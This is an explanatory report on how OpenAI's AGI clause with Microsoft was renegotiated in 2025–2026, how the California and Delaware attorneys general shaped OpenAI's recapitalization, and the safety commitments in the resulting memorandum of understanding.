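### The 2025 dispute and the expert panel

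By late 2024 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a more ordinary company. OpenAI needed Microsoft's cooperation because the 2019 partnership restricted its ability to raise capital. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone*, the companies' talks covered Microsoft's equity, its exclusive position as cloud provider and its 20% share of OpenAI's revenue.

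The AGI clause gave Microsoft reason to worry during these talks. OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI, as Fortune (2025) noted, and Microsoft had agreed not to pursue AGI itself until 2030, according to The Decoder. Microsoft could therefore lose access to OpenAI's best technology after years of being barred from building a replacement. OpenAI, in turn, couldn't restructure as it wished without Microsoft's support. The negotiations took nearly a year and reportedly strained relations. The companies signed a non-binding memorandum in September 2025 and a definitive agreement on 28 October, the day OpenAI completed its recapitalization, which turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit's control.

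Microsoft ended up with a stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI, worth about $135 billion. OpenAI also agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). The announcement didn't define AGI, name the panel's members, or explain how the companies would choose them.

The panel could reject a premature declaration of AGI but, on the published terms, couldn't start an inquiry itself, because it had nothing to verify until OpenAI made a declaration. If OpenAI built AGI and didn't declare it, perhaps because it still needed Microsoft's computing power, nobody could put the question to the panel.

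A verified declaration would also have taken less away from Microsoft than before. Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", a phrase the companies did not explain. Only its rights to research could end early, when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. Research meant OpenAI's confidential development methods and models intended only for research or internal use. It did not include the architecture or weights (the learned numbers needed to run a model) of other models. So if OpenAI had sold its first AGI as a product, Microsoft would have kept its rights to it through 2032, but if OpenAI had used it only internally, Microsoft would have lost those rights once the panel verified it as AGI.

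Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with others. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models had to stay within limits on computing power, but OpenAI said the limits were significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models at the time.

In return OpenAI got Microsoft's support for the recapitalization and more freedom to work with other companies. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, though OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

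### The April 2026 amendment

Amazon upset this settlement within months. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that Amazon announced plans in February 2026 to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. It also reports that Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, became the exclusive outside distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running teams of AI agents. In a joint statement with Microsoft on 27 February, OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged.

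Microsoft was concerned that OpenAI's plans to sell through Amazon might violate the Azure contract, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, which cites The Information. Microsoft did not go to court. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft's, Satya Nadella, reportedly negotiated an amended agreement personally. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 27 April, two months after the joint statement.

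| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to research | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel verified AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |
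| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | Reportedly 20% of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models on Azure | None |
| Where OpenAI could sell | Azure only, until AGI, for most direct access to its models by other companies' software | Any cloud, with new products normally on Azure first |

The term "AGI" does not appear in the April announcement. OpenAI's payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison inferred from this phrase that the clause no longer applied. The Verge, The Decoder and Foley came to the same conclusion. They are very probably right about the payments and the licence to models. Nobody outside the companies can be sure about the research rights, which might still end if a panel verified AGI, assuming the panel still exists.

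On an earnings call two days later, Nadella told investors that Microsoft had "a frontier model, royalty-free", with all the IP rights until 2032, and said "we fully plan to exploit it", according to Neowin's *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings*.

### What a declaration would have cost Microsoft

The revenue share is the easiest part of the clause to value. OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, which in 2024 it projected would be $4 billion that year. At that level, an AGI declaration that ended the payments would have cost Microsoft about $800 million a year, a small amount for Microsoft.

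The sum grew quickly with OpenAI's sales. According to The Standard's *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue sharing at US$38 billion*, The Information reported in May 2026, citing one person, that the new cap was $38 billion in total, but Reuters couldn't immediately verify this. AI Magazine's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn in New Deal* gives an estimate that the cap would save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030. Together, these figures imply that OpenAI would have paid about $135 billion without a cap (38 + 97). If that covers the five years from 2026 to 2030, the average is $27 billion a year, about twice the roughly $13 billion Microsoft had invested in OpenAI since 2019.

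If the October 2025 terms had stayed in force and the panel had verified AGI on 1 January 2028, Microsoft would have lost three years of payments, worth about $81 billion at the average rate. The loss would probably have been larger, because OpenAI's revenue was rising and the later payments would have been the largest.

A threat to cause that loss is worth less than the loss itself, because the panel might not have verified a declaration. Microsoft should have been willing to pay up to about $8 billion to remove the risk if it put the chance of a verified declaration by that date at one in ten, and up to $27 billion if it put the chance at one in three. These figures leave out exclusivity and research rights, which have no published price, and treat a dollar in 2030 as equal to a dollar today. They still roughly indicate what OpenAI could ask for giving up the clause in April 2026.

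By these estimates OpenAI got much more than that. It cut $97 billion from its expected payments, so Microsoft must have had other reasons to agree. One was that Microsoft no longer had to pay OpenAI a share of its own sales. Another was that Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, before dilution by later investors, and so would recover perhaps $26 billion of the $97 billion through its shares. Microsoft also needed OpenAI to stay solvent. OpenAI accounted for about $281 billion (45%) of the $625 billion in cloud orders that Microsoft reported early in 2026, and PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) calculates that without the cap OpenAI could not break even before its infrastructure bills peak.

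PitchBook expects OpenAI's revenue-share payments to reach the cap around 2028. If so, the April amendment will end the payments at about the same time as a verified declaration of AGI in 2028 would have, but OpenAI won't have to build AGI or persuade any experts that it has.

Microsoft had built OpenAI's models into its own products, and before October 2025 a declaration of AGI could have ended its right to use any post-AGI models. That loss would have been much harder to price. OpenAI's bargaining position was therefore strongest in 2025, when it needed Microsoft's support for the recapitalization. In those talks Microsoft secured rights to post-AGI models through 2032, which removed most of its exposure before the two chief executives discussed Amazon.

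### A protection that two companies could trade

The AGI clause was meant to benefit humanity but gave it no rights. The right to keep AGI from Microsoft belonged to OpenAI, and originally only its board could use it. Microsoft, the only other party, never had a reason to want the clause enforced, and it gained from any change that made the exclusion narrower or harder to invoke. In the earlier example of Larch, the imaginary lab that promises not to arm anyone, the cloud company at least starts out wanting its clause enforced.

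OpenAI's board was therefore the only body that could uphold the clause, and it had mixed motives because it was responsible for both the mission and a company that depended on Microsoft's money and computers. As late as March 2026, OpenAI was warning prospective investors that Microsoft provided "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", according to The Standard's *OpenAI warns Microsoft ties pose risk ahead of potential IPO, CNBC reports*. The board's membership also changed after November 2023, when the directors dismissed Altman and he returned within days. A later board that wanted to declare AGI against management's wishes would have had to consider that its members might be replaced too.

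On this evidence the clause was *renegotiated*. No one ever declared AGI under it, so nobody learned whether OpenAI's board would have used it against its largest backer. Microsoft's early rights to future models, the profit test, the panel and the extension to 2032 all weakened the exclusion, and the companies agreed to each of them privately before disclosing them, if they disclosed them at all.

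It isn't clear that using the clause would have protected anyone, either. If the board had shut Microsoft out, OpenAI would have held AGI alone, and nothing in the published terms required it to share the technology or test it more carefully. Michigan Public's *In court, Elon Musk accuses OpenAI of trying to 'have your cake'* (2026) reports that Musk asked at the trial whether people really wanted Microsoft controlling AGI, appealing to a fear that the clause had addressed. Nadella testified that the agreement gave Microsoft rights to intellectual property and not control of OpenAI, according to Redmond Magazine (2026). His testimony is compatible with that fear, because Microsoft could have used a very powerful system for its own purposes without having any say over OpenAI.

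The clause made more sense as part of OpenAI's original structure. Investors' profits were capped, the nonprofit was entitled to the rest, and the clause kept AGI out of a commercial partner's hands. The recapitalization removed the caps and gave everyone ordinary shares. After that, any money OpenAI saved by declaring AGI would have gone to shareholders in proportion to their holdings. OpenAI's *Our structure* shows that Microsoft's holding was slightly larger than the nonprofit's 26% at the time of the restructuring.

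### Whether the clause worked as a bargaining tool

A defender of OpenAI could accept all of this and still argue that the clause served its purpose. OpenAI was a small research company that had committed its cloud business and a fifth of its revenue to Microsoft, one of the richest companies in the world. The right to cut Microsoft off was one of the few threats it had, and it used that threat to get out of the worst terms. OpenAI can now sell through any cloud and pay Microsoft a limited sum, which leaves it less dependent on Microsoft. For governance, that may be worth more than a clause that no board would dare to use.

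The timing gives this argument some support. Microsoft insisted on the panel and the post-AGI rights in the negotiation where it supported the recapitalization, so it presumably valued them. But no one involved has publicly said how much the clause was worth, and the calculation above suggests that the clause explains only part of what OpenAI obtained in 2026. The Amazon quarrel and Microsoft's interest in a solvent OpenAI probably explain much of the rest.

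The bigger difficulty is that the savings from using the clause as a bargaining tool go to OpenAI Group, the for-profit company, which can spend them on computing power. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, benefits through its 26% stake, whose share of the estimated $97 billion would be roughly $25 billion before dilution. That is a large sum for a charity, and Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, has argued that the nonprofit can do more good as the company's success makes its stake more valuable. But OpenAI originally told the public that it would hold back a technology, which is a different kind of benefit from extra money for philanthropy. Once OpenAI had sold the clause, nobody, including its board, could use it when AGI arrived.

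### Whether anyone could have enforced it

Many commentators thought the clause was unworkable from the start. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares it to a partnership that dissolves after an event nobody can identify, and argues that the secrecy of the terms and the sums at stake made a contract dispute "almost inevitable".

A vague contract term can still be enforceable, because judges often work out what an unclear phrase means from the rest of the document and the way the parties behaved. The early AGI clause was also less vague than it looks, because it left the decision to OpenAI's board. A court reviewing that decision wouldn't have to settle what AGI is. It would usually ask whether the board decided honestly and within its powers, since American contracts generally carry an implied duty of good faith. Microsoft would have had a strong case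 if the board had declared AGI in 2022 on the basis of a chatbot, but it might well have lost if the board had done so after carefully reviewing a system that could do most office work.

OpenAI would have found the clause harder to enforce than that suggests. It hosted its models on Azure, so it would have been ordering Microsoft to stop using the models while still paying Microsoft to host them. Microsoft would probably have asked a judge to let it keep its access until the case ended. That could take years, and a delay that long matters a great deal in this industry.

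OpenAI and Microsoft made the AGI clause less vague in two steps, both of which weakened OpenAI's board. First they adopted a profit target, which is easier to measure than intelligence, though there was still room to argue about whether a system "could" earn $100 billion or had to have earned it. The target also postponed any finding of AGI for as long as OpenAI lost money. Then they added an independent panel, which could have ruled quickly and credibly on almost any definition. That would have been a sensible way to fix the original clause, but by then the clause no longer kept OpenAI's commercial models from Microsoft. The undefined trigger explains why both companies wanted a change, but not why they let Microsoft have AGI through 2032, since they could have appointed a panel without agreeing to that.

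### Who else could have objected

Members of the public could not have sued, because outsiders can rarely enforce a commercial contract. OpenAI's directors could have voted against the change, but the board approved the recapitalization unanimously. Shareholders with the 2% stake needed to sue over the company's mission would mostly have gained from lower payments to Microsoft. Competition regulators could have acted against Microsoft's exclusive rights, and Wes Miller, an analyst quoted by Foley, thought ending those rights should help to "distract" regulators worried about customers being locked in. But these regulators were concerned with customers and rivals, and had no particular reason to care whether AGI stayed with a nonprofit.

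The attorneys general of California and Delaware had the best claim to object, because they supervise the nonprofit and its assets. They could have argued that the board's power to withhold AGI was itself a charitable asset, perhaps the nonprofit's most important, and that the nonprofit shouldn't give up that power to help a business raise capital. They had leverage in October 2025, when OpenAI needed them not to oppose the recapitalization. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune then that his office had secured concessions on the use of charitable assets, safety and OpenAI's staying in California, but he did not mention the AGI clause. Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection to the recapitalization.

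Objecting in April 2026 would have been much harder. Microsoft already had its rights to post-AGI models, and the amendment mainly ended its exclusivity and limited what it could collect. An attorney general could have asked the Foundation's directors, who appoint the whole board of OpenAI Group, why they let the last of the clause be removed. The directors could have replied that the change had made the Foundation's shares more valuable and reduced Microsoft's influence over the company. To win, the attorney general would have needed to show that the mission required keeping AGI from Microsoft, even though six months earlier both states had let a restructuring proceed alongside a contract that gave Microsoft access to it.

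## How two attorneys general changed OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, changed OpenAI's restructuring without suing the company, though they did not change Microsoft's accompanying access to AGI. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have made its nonprofit a philanthropy with shares in the business but no control over it. When the recapitalization closed ten months later, the nonprofit still appointed the company's directors and owned 26% of its stock.

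### Why both states had a say

Jennings had authority because OpenAI incorporated its nonprofit in Delaware in 2015, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. Her office names OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity" in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025).

Bonta had authority because California's law on supervising charities covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets there, according to the memorandum he later signed with OpenAI (California Attorney General, 2025). OpenAI's nonprofit has its headquarters in California and has been on the state's register of charitable trusts since 2017.

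OpenAI could have disputed California's role. The law of the state of incorporation normally governs a corporation's internal affairs, and directors' duties to a nonprofit's mission look like an internal affair. In April 2025, a group of charities, labor leaders and foundations argued in San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that California could protect the assets of an out-of-state nonprofit that had built them up in California and had little contact with the state where it incorporated. OpenAI's lawyers reserved their argument against this, but told Bonta there was no point in having the dispute during a period of "productive cooperation". Nobody has ruled on the question.

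OpenAI wanted each attorney general to promise not to object to its restructuring. Neither office issues permits for such deals, but either attorney general could have sued, accusing the nonprofit's directors of misusing charitable assets, and asked a judge for an injunction to delay the restructuring until the case ended. OpenAI's founding certificate would have supported such a suit because it made the nonprofit's property "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes.

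An attorney general could also have demanded a fair price for whatever the nonprofit gave up. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025) describes a Californian precedent. In the 1990s the health insurer Blue Cross of California moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary and ended up giving more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, wanted OpenAI's investors to pay a separate charity a premium for control. In October 2024, when investors valued the whole company at $157 billion, he put that premium at $30 billion or more.

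### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, the nonprofit's board kept formal control of the whole enterprise. A group of former employees later told a federal court that this control was a "fundamental safeguard" against the company straying from its mission.

In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Most employees threatened to quit unless he came back, and Microsoft also pressured the board. Within days Altman was chief executive again and the directors most critical of him had resigned.

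The petitioners of April 2025 thought the employees and Microsoft had acted to protect their financial stakes. OpenAI's lawyers said there was "zero support for that outrageous claim", and that the nonprofit came out of the episode stronger, with five new independent directors, a tighter policy on conflicts of interest and a whistleblower hotline. The hundreds of people involved probably had different mixtures of loyalty and self-interest, and outsiders can't settle the dispute. On either account, the board clearly had the legal right to dismiss its chief executive but could not make the dismissal last. Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business.

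An attorney general is harder to overrule in this way, because employees can't lift an injunction by resigning, even if they all leave. Public Citizen began asking both states to investigate after the crisis, but Jennings didn't open her review until October 2024, nearly eleven months later, when OpenAI's restructuring plans were already in the news.

### The plan to end the nonprofit's control

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors on terms that gave it two years to become a for-profit business. If it failed to do so, their money would turn into debt. Jennings started her review on 9 October, a week after the news of that deal, and hired outside lawyers from Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman and financial analysts from Moelis & Company. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025), her spokesman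 said that the state doesn't often intervene in a corporation's charter, and that the usual cases concern nonprofit hospitals.

Bonta's office wrote to OpenAI on 6 December. It quoted the dedication of the nonprofit's assets and asked how OpenAI planned to transfer them and what they were worth. Within a week Meta, a competitor of OpenAI, also wrote to Bonta, urging him to stop the conversion. It reasonably warned that startups would copy the method and enjoy a charity's tax status until they began to make money.

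OpenAI published its plan on 27 December. The for-profit arm would become a Delaware public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares at a fair valuation, hire its own staff and pursue charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

The December plan would have cut the attorneys general off from the part of OpenAI that builds AI. They supervise charities, so their authority over the business depended on the nonprofit's control of it. Under the plan, they would have supervised a grant-making foundation, and only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares could have sued the company for neglecting its public benefit.

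Three days later Jennings disclosed her investigation in a brief to the federal court hearing Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk's side welcomed her interest but said she had come too late and had neglected her duties as a regulator, according to Mealey's *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (2025). In March 2025 the judge refused to block the conversion while the case went on. She thought it was a "toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025) reports. An attorney general probably would not have faced this obstacle, since the state's authority covers a charity's assets in general and doesn't depend on what one donor was told.

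### Letters, petitions and a refusal

With the court unwilling to intervene early, opponents concentrated on the two attorneys general. The petition of 9 April asked Bonta to sue, halt the restructuring, determine the full value of the nonprofit's assets and move them to one or more independent charities. The petitioners accepted that the 2019 structure had been lawful, but only because it left the nonprofit's board in clear control of the business. They cited the legal scholars Ellen Aprill, Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, who had described the arrangement as "painstakingly structured" to protect the nonprofit's charitable status. On this reasoning, ending the board's control would remove the arrangement's legal basis.

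The petitioners also objected to a 2020 amendment to OpenAI's certificate. The 2015 certificate committed OpenAI to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", and the amendment replaced this with the present mission. They argued that OpenAI could not lawfully use donations made before the amendment for the new purpose.

Later in April, a coalition called Not For Private Gain sent both attorneys general an open letter. The signatories included several former OpenAI researchers, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and Scott Aaronson, according to Fortune.

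Musk had asked Bonta for permission to sue in the state's name. Bonta's office refused on 14 April, which left any claim on California's behalf to Bonta. MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025) reports that the office wrote that a private person who sues for the state normally has no personal stake in the outcome, and that Musk appeared to want the charitable assets for his own use. In February, he had led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets.

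### OpenAI's reversal and its written defense

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The for-profit arm would still become a public benefit corporation, but the nonprofit would appoint its directors and could remove them. OpenAI also said it would remove the limits on investors' profits, a change that drew less attention.

Ten days later, on 15 May, OpenAI's lawyers answered the April petition in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They told Bonta that it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control over its core work. That was correct by then, but the petitioners had written on 9 April, when the December plan still stood, and had quoted the plan accurately.

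The rest of the defense had more substance. The lawyers said that the nonprofit's charitable assets were mainly its financial interests in the for-profit arm, and that nobody had diverted those. They said that in 2019 the nonprofit had exchanged its technology for a stake that an independent valuer judged to be worth the same. They also argued that a nonprofit could properly pursue its mission through a business it controlled, as the Mozilla Foundation does with the company that makes the Firefox browser. The health insurers of the 1990s were different, they said, because those insurers had converted into for-profit companies, which OpenAI's nonprofit was not doing, and because the states had acted under statutes written for health facilities.

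This last argument is strong against the remedy the petitioners wanted, because a charity that keeps control has not sold it. It is weaker on whether the nonprofit would get a fair price. The nonprofit was about to exchange its claim on all profits above the caps for ordinary shares, and it could receive too little in that exchange even if it kept all its votes.

The letter also gave OpenAI's main justification for restructuring. Its unusual structure had driven away many potential investors, and those who did invest had made their money conditional on changes soon. Without the money, the lawyers argued, companies with no charitable mission would build AGI first. OpenAI's 2018 charter partly supports this view, because it commits the organization to staying at the cutting edge of AI.

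### From the reversal to the October decisions

The two offices spent the following months working out the details. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Jennings wanted the safety mission to take precedence over profit, the nonprofit to keep control, and the nonprofit to get fair treatment in money and access to OpenAI's technology.

During the same period, after a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide, Bonta spoke to Altman and other executives about that case and other reports of harm to children. In late September he said that their response had "encouraged" him, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Charity law barely covers the risks chatbots pose to teenagers, but Bonta could raise them with the chief executive while OpenAI was waiting for his decision on the restructuring. His memorandum commits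 the company to keep working on risks to teens.

OpenAI also had some leverage. In September the Wall Street Journal reported a leak that executives were seriously considering leaving California, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Finalizes Restructuring With Nonprofit In Control, State AG OKs It*. Altman assured Bonta in mid-October that the company would stay and expand, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's pledge to stay in California helped clear path*, which also cites the Wall Street Journal. The Daily Journal's *Bonta approves OpenAI restructuring, saying he got concessions* (2025) describes "a heavy lobbying campaign" before the decision. California's memorandum lists keeping OpenAI's headquarters in the state as its first item, and its preamble discusses jobs and tax revenue at length.

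OpenAI gave formal notice of the transaction on 10 and 13 October. California signed its memorandum on 27 October, and Jennings issued her statement of no objection the next day. In return, OpenAI accepted conditions, including a safety committee under the nonprofit with the power to halt a release.

### What the nonprofit owned before and after

The nonprofit's stake under the old structure is hard to value. A 2023 press report put its equity at about 2%, but it was also entitled to all profits above the investors' caps. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) describes what happened to the stake afterwards.

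| | Nonprofit's share | Value | Profits above the caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of 2019–2025 | About 2% | Not published | All |
| Reported in January 2025 | 9–19% | About $30 billion | None |
| Recapitalization, October 2025 | 26% | About $130 billion | None, but a warrant for more shares |

The January percentage is a range, 9–19%, because OpenAI's valuation was rising from $157 billion to $340 billion. By October the company was worth about $500 billion, so the nonprofit's stake would have grown to $45–95 billion even at the same percentage. The increase to 26% accounts for the other $35–85 billion of its roughly $130 billion stake. Microsoft held 27%, and the remaining 47% or so went to employees and other investors.

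The old terms would have been better for the nonprofit only if OpenAI pays out enough money over its lifetime. How much is enough depends on the caps, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed. Suppose, for illustration, that they totaled $300 billion. If OpenAI paid out $300 billion over its lifetime, the nonprofit would receive about $6 billion on the old terms and $78 billion on the new ones. If it paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would receive $706 billion on the old terms and $260 billion on the new ones. The old terms become better once the total passes roughly $400 billion.

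The new terms are therefore much better for the charity if OpenAI becomes an ordinary successful company, and much worse if AGI makes it as profitable as its founders once imagined, which is the case they designed the caps for. The warrant restores part of the loss by giving the nonprofit extra shares if the value of OpenAI's stock rises at least tenfold in fifteen years, or about 17% a year. OpenAI calls the extra equity "significant" but hasn't said how many shares it means. Not For Private Gain also warns that the warrant could give the nonprofit a reason to favor speed when caution would be better.

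### Who changed OpenAI's mind

OpenAI gave the attorneys general some credit for the reversal. In its May letter, OpenAI said the nonprofit's board had decided to keep control after talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, also acknowledged changing the plan in discussion with the two states. Jennings's office claims that the reversal followed its "prompting". Both sides had reasons to say so, because the officials wanted credit and OpenAI wanted their consent, but they agree that the attorneys general influenced the decision.

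There is also evidence that OpenAI's management had its own reasons to want the nonprofit in control. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI, after Musk's bid, was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit as a defense against a hostile takeover. Most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so the arrangement protects them from outside shareholders. OpenAI may already have been partly inclined to accept nonprofit control when the attorneys general asked for it.

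The influence of Jennings and Bonta shows more clearly in the terms that OpenAI's management had little reason to want. To defend itself against Musk, OpenAI needed a friendly shareholder with the votes to choose directors. That defense didn't require a rule that directors ignore profit in decisions about safety, or regular meetings with state officials, so those terms very probably came from the attorneys general.

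Musk's lawsuit seems to have had a less direct effect. OpenAI reversed its plan two months after the judge refused to block it, so no court order forced the change. But a trial was still coming, and the judge had called a central question a toss-up, so OpenAI could not count on winning. Musk's bid may also have helped raise the nonprofit's price. The petitioners said observers saw the bid as a floor, and the figures reported afterwards were higher. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* opposed a later plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake, more than three times the January figure. OpenAI called the bid a sham, and the company's rising valuation would have pushed the price up anyway.

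The threat of a lawsuit was so effective because OpenAI's investors had set deadlines. Besides the two-year limit in the 2024 deal, OpenAI had to restructure by the end of 2025 to receive all of a $40 billion round led by the Japanese company SoftBank. A state that sued in the summer could have made OpenAI miss that deadline with an injunction that lasted until January, even without winning the case. The investors were not asking for nonprofit control, and without the attorneys general, their deadlines would have pushed OpenAI toward finishing the December plan.

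The effect of public pressure is the hardest to measure. OpenAI mentioned civic leaders before it mentioned the attorneys general, and Not For Private Gain counts the final terms as meeting many of its demands. But Bonta rejected the April petitioners' main request, to move the assets to an independent charity. The campaigners could not stop the deal themselves, but they probably made it easier for two elected officials to hold out against a popular and very rich company, and gave them arguments for doing so.

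This suggests that OpenAI would have carried out something close to the December plan if Jennings and Bonta had not intervened, perhaps with extra votes for the nonprofit to keep Musk away. The promise that a nonprofit would control OpenAI and collect its excess profits was renegotiated, and unlike with the AGI clause, outsiders whose job was to represent the public took part.

### Whether the outcome still breached the charitable purpose

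Many of the people who had asked for the intervention were unhappy with the result. Not For Private Gain called it a "substantial improvement" on the December plan but still "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". The nonprofit used to manage the business, and its mission came before profit in every decision. Now the mission takes precedence only on safety and security. On other matters, such as lobbying against regulation, directors may balance it against the stockholders' interests. The nonprofit has also lost the right to govern AGI, which Altman told the Senate in 2023 was "explicitly reserved" for it.

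The coalition doubts that the nonprofit will use the control it has kept. All but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board when the deal closed, and they owe different duties in the two roles. Like the nonprofit, the other shareholders can remove company directors, but they need a two-thirds vote and can remove no more than a third of the board in any year. They could use this power against directors who they think give the mission too much weight.

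Public Citizen goes further, arguing that OpenAI has operated as a for-profit company since at least November 2023 and that the nonprofit's control is a formality. On that view, preserving the nonprofit's control accomplishes nothing, and the only real remedy is to pay the full value to a charity that OpenAI does not run. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, criticized the attorneys general themselves, saying they could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal" (Bloomberg, *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring*, 2025).

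Jennings had been working on the deal for more than a year, with her own bankers, so it was not especially hasty, although only about two weeks passed between OpenAI's formal notice and California's signature. She answered critics of the deal's substance by pointing to the structure she had secured, which "requires primacy for safety and security". She also warned that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom" if OpenAI failed the public. Bonta promised to keep a close eye on the company.

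Charity law did not require the new structure to be the best one for humanity, and neither official claimed that it was. Directors have considerable freedom in choosing how to pursue a mission, so an attorney general who sued would have had to show that no loyal director could have accepted this bargain. OpenAI would have answered that a poor nonprofit in full control of a second-rate laboratory would do little for humanity. Critics would have cited another passage of the charter, in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first, and to help it. If the mission can require OpenAI to stop competing, staying ahead can't be a sufficient reason to give up control. I doubt a judge would have wanted to choose between these readings, and a loss would have left the states without their conditions.

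The non-objection is also narrower than the "approval" that much of the press reported. The California Attorney General agreed not to object based on information OpenAI had given him, including that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit. He made no finding that OpenAI's past conduct was lawful, and he expressly reserved all his rights. OpenAI has nonetheless relied on the two decisions in court, arguing that Musk is trying to "usurp" the states' authority, according to MLex's *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states’ authority over for-profit transition*.

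Critics have tried to use the same reservation. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic organizations, asked Bonta to revisit the deal because of evidence from the Musk trial, as Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) reports. If that evidence showed that OpenAI had omitted or misstated something material, Bonta would have grounds to object. But undoing the restructuring would be far harder than stopping it would have been.

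## What OpenAI promised the attorneys general, and the first year of compliance

In return for Bonta's agreement not to object, OpenAI's nonprofit signed a six-page memorandum of understanding on 27 October 2025. The memorandum (California Department of Justice, 2025) has 21 numbered paragraphs on what OpenAI will do and seven more of legal terms. Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day with her own conditions, which largely match those in the memorandum. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions and cites both documents for most of them.

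The memorandum works much like a contract. Bonta gave something in exchange for OpenAI's commitments, which follow the words "It is therefore agreed". But the commitments also appear under the heading "Representations", which lawyers normally use for statements of fact that the other side relies on. Bonta could ask a judge to order OpenAI to keep a promise, but if a representation proved false, he would have to try to reopen the restructuring itself. Most of the paragraphs describe future conduct, so a court would probably treat them as promises.

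The nonprofit is the only OpenAI entity that is party to the memorandum, although several paragraphs describe what OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells the models, will do. If the company's executives refused to meet state officials, Bonta's claim under the memorandum would be against the nonprofit, for failing to control its subsidiary. The lawyer who signed for the nonprofit was deputy general counsel of one of OpenAI's operating companies. Members of the public get no rights under the memorandum because its terms apply only to the two parties.

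### Safety decisions and the committee behind them

Paragraph 8 requires OpenAI's certificate of incorporation to say that the company's board may consider only the mission on safety and security issues, instead of balancing it against other interests as a PBC's board usually does. If delaying a finished model for three more months of testing would cost $5 billion in sales, OpenAI's directors could not count that loss as a reason to release the model now, though directors of an ordinary PBC could.

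OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the company has suggested that releasing AI broadly is one of the better ways to make it safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A director who sincerely believes this can vote for an early release while thinking only of the mission. Paragraph 8 therefore restricts directors' motives without requiring them to be cautious. It also leaves some room to argue about what counts as a safety issue, although every matter the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) decides counts as one.

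The SSC began in May 2024 with much less power than it has now. OpenAI (2024) announced it as a group of directors who would make recommendations to the full board. Altman, the chief executive, was one of its first members, so he helped review his own company's safety decisions. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined later and became its chair. In September 2024 the nonprofit's board adopted a written resolution on the committee's authority, and the memorandum uses that resolution as its baseline.

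Paragraph 9 makes the SSC a committee of the nonprofit and requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Under paragraph 11, the committee can demand safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release. Its power therefore doesn't depend on thresholds that OpenAI writes.

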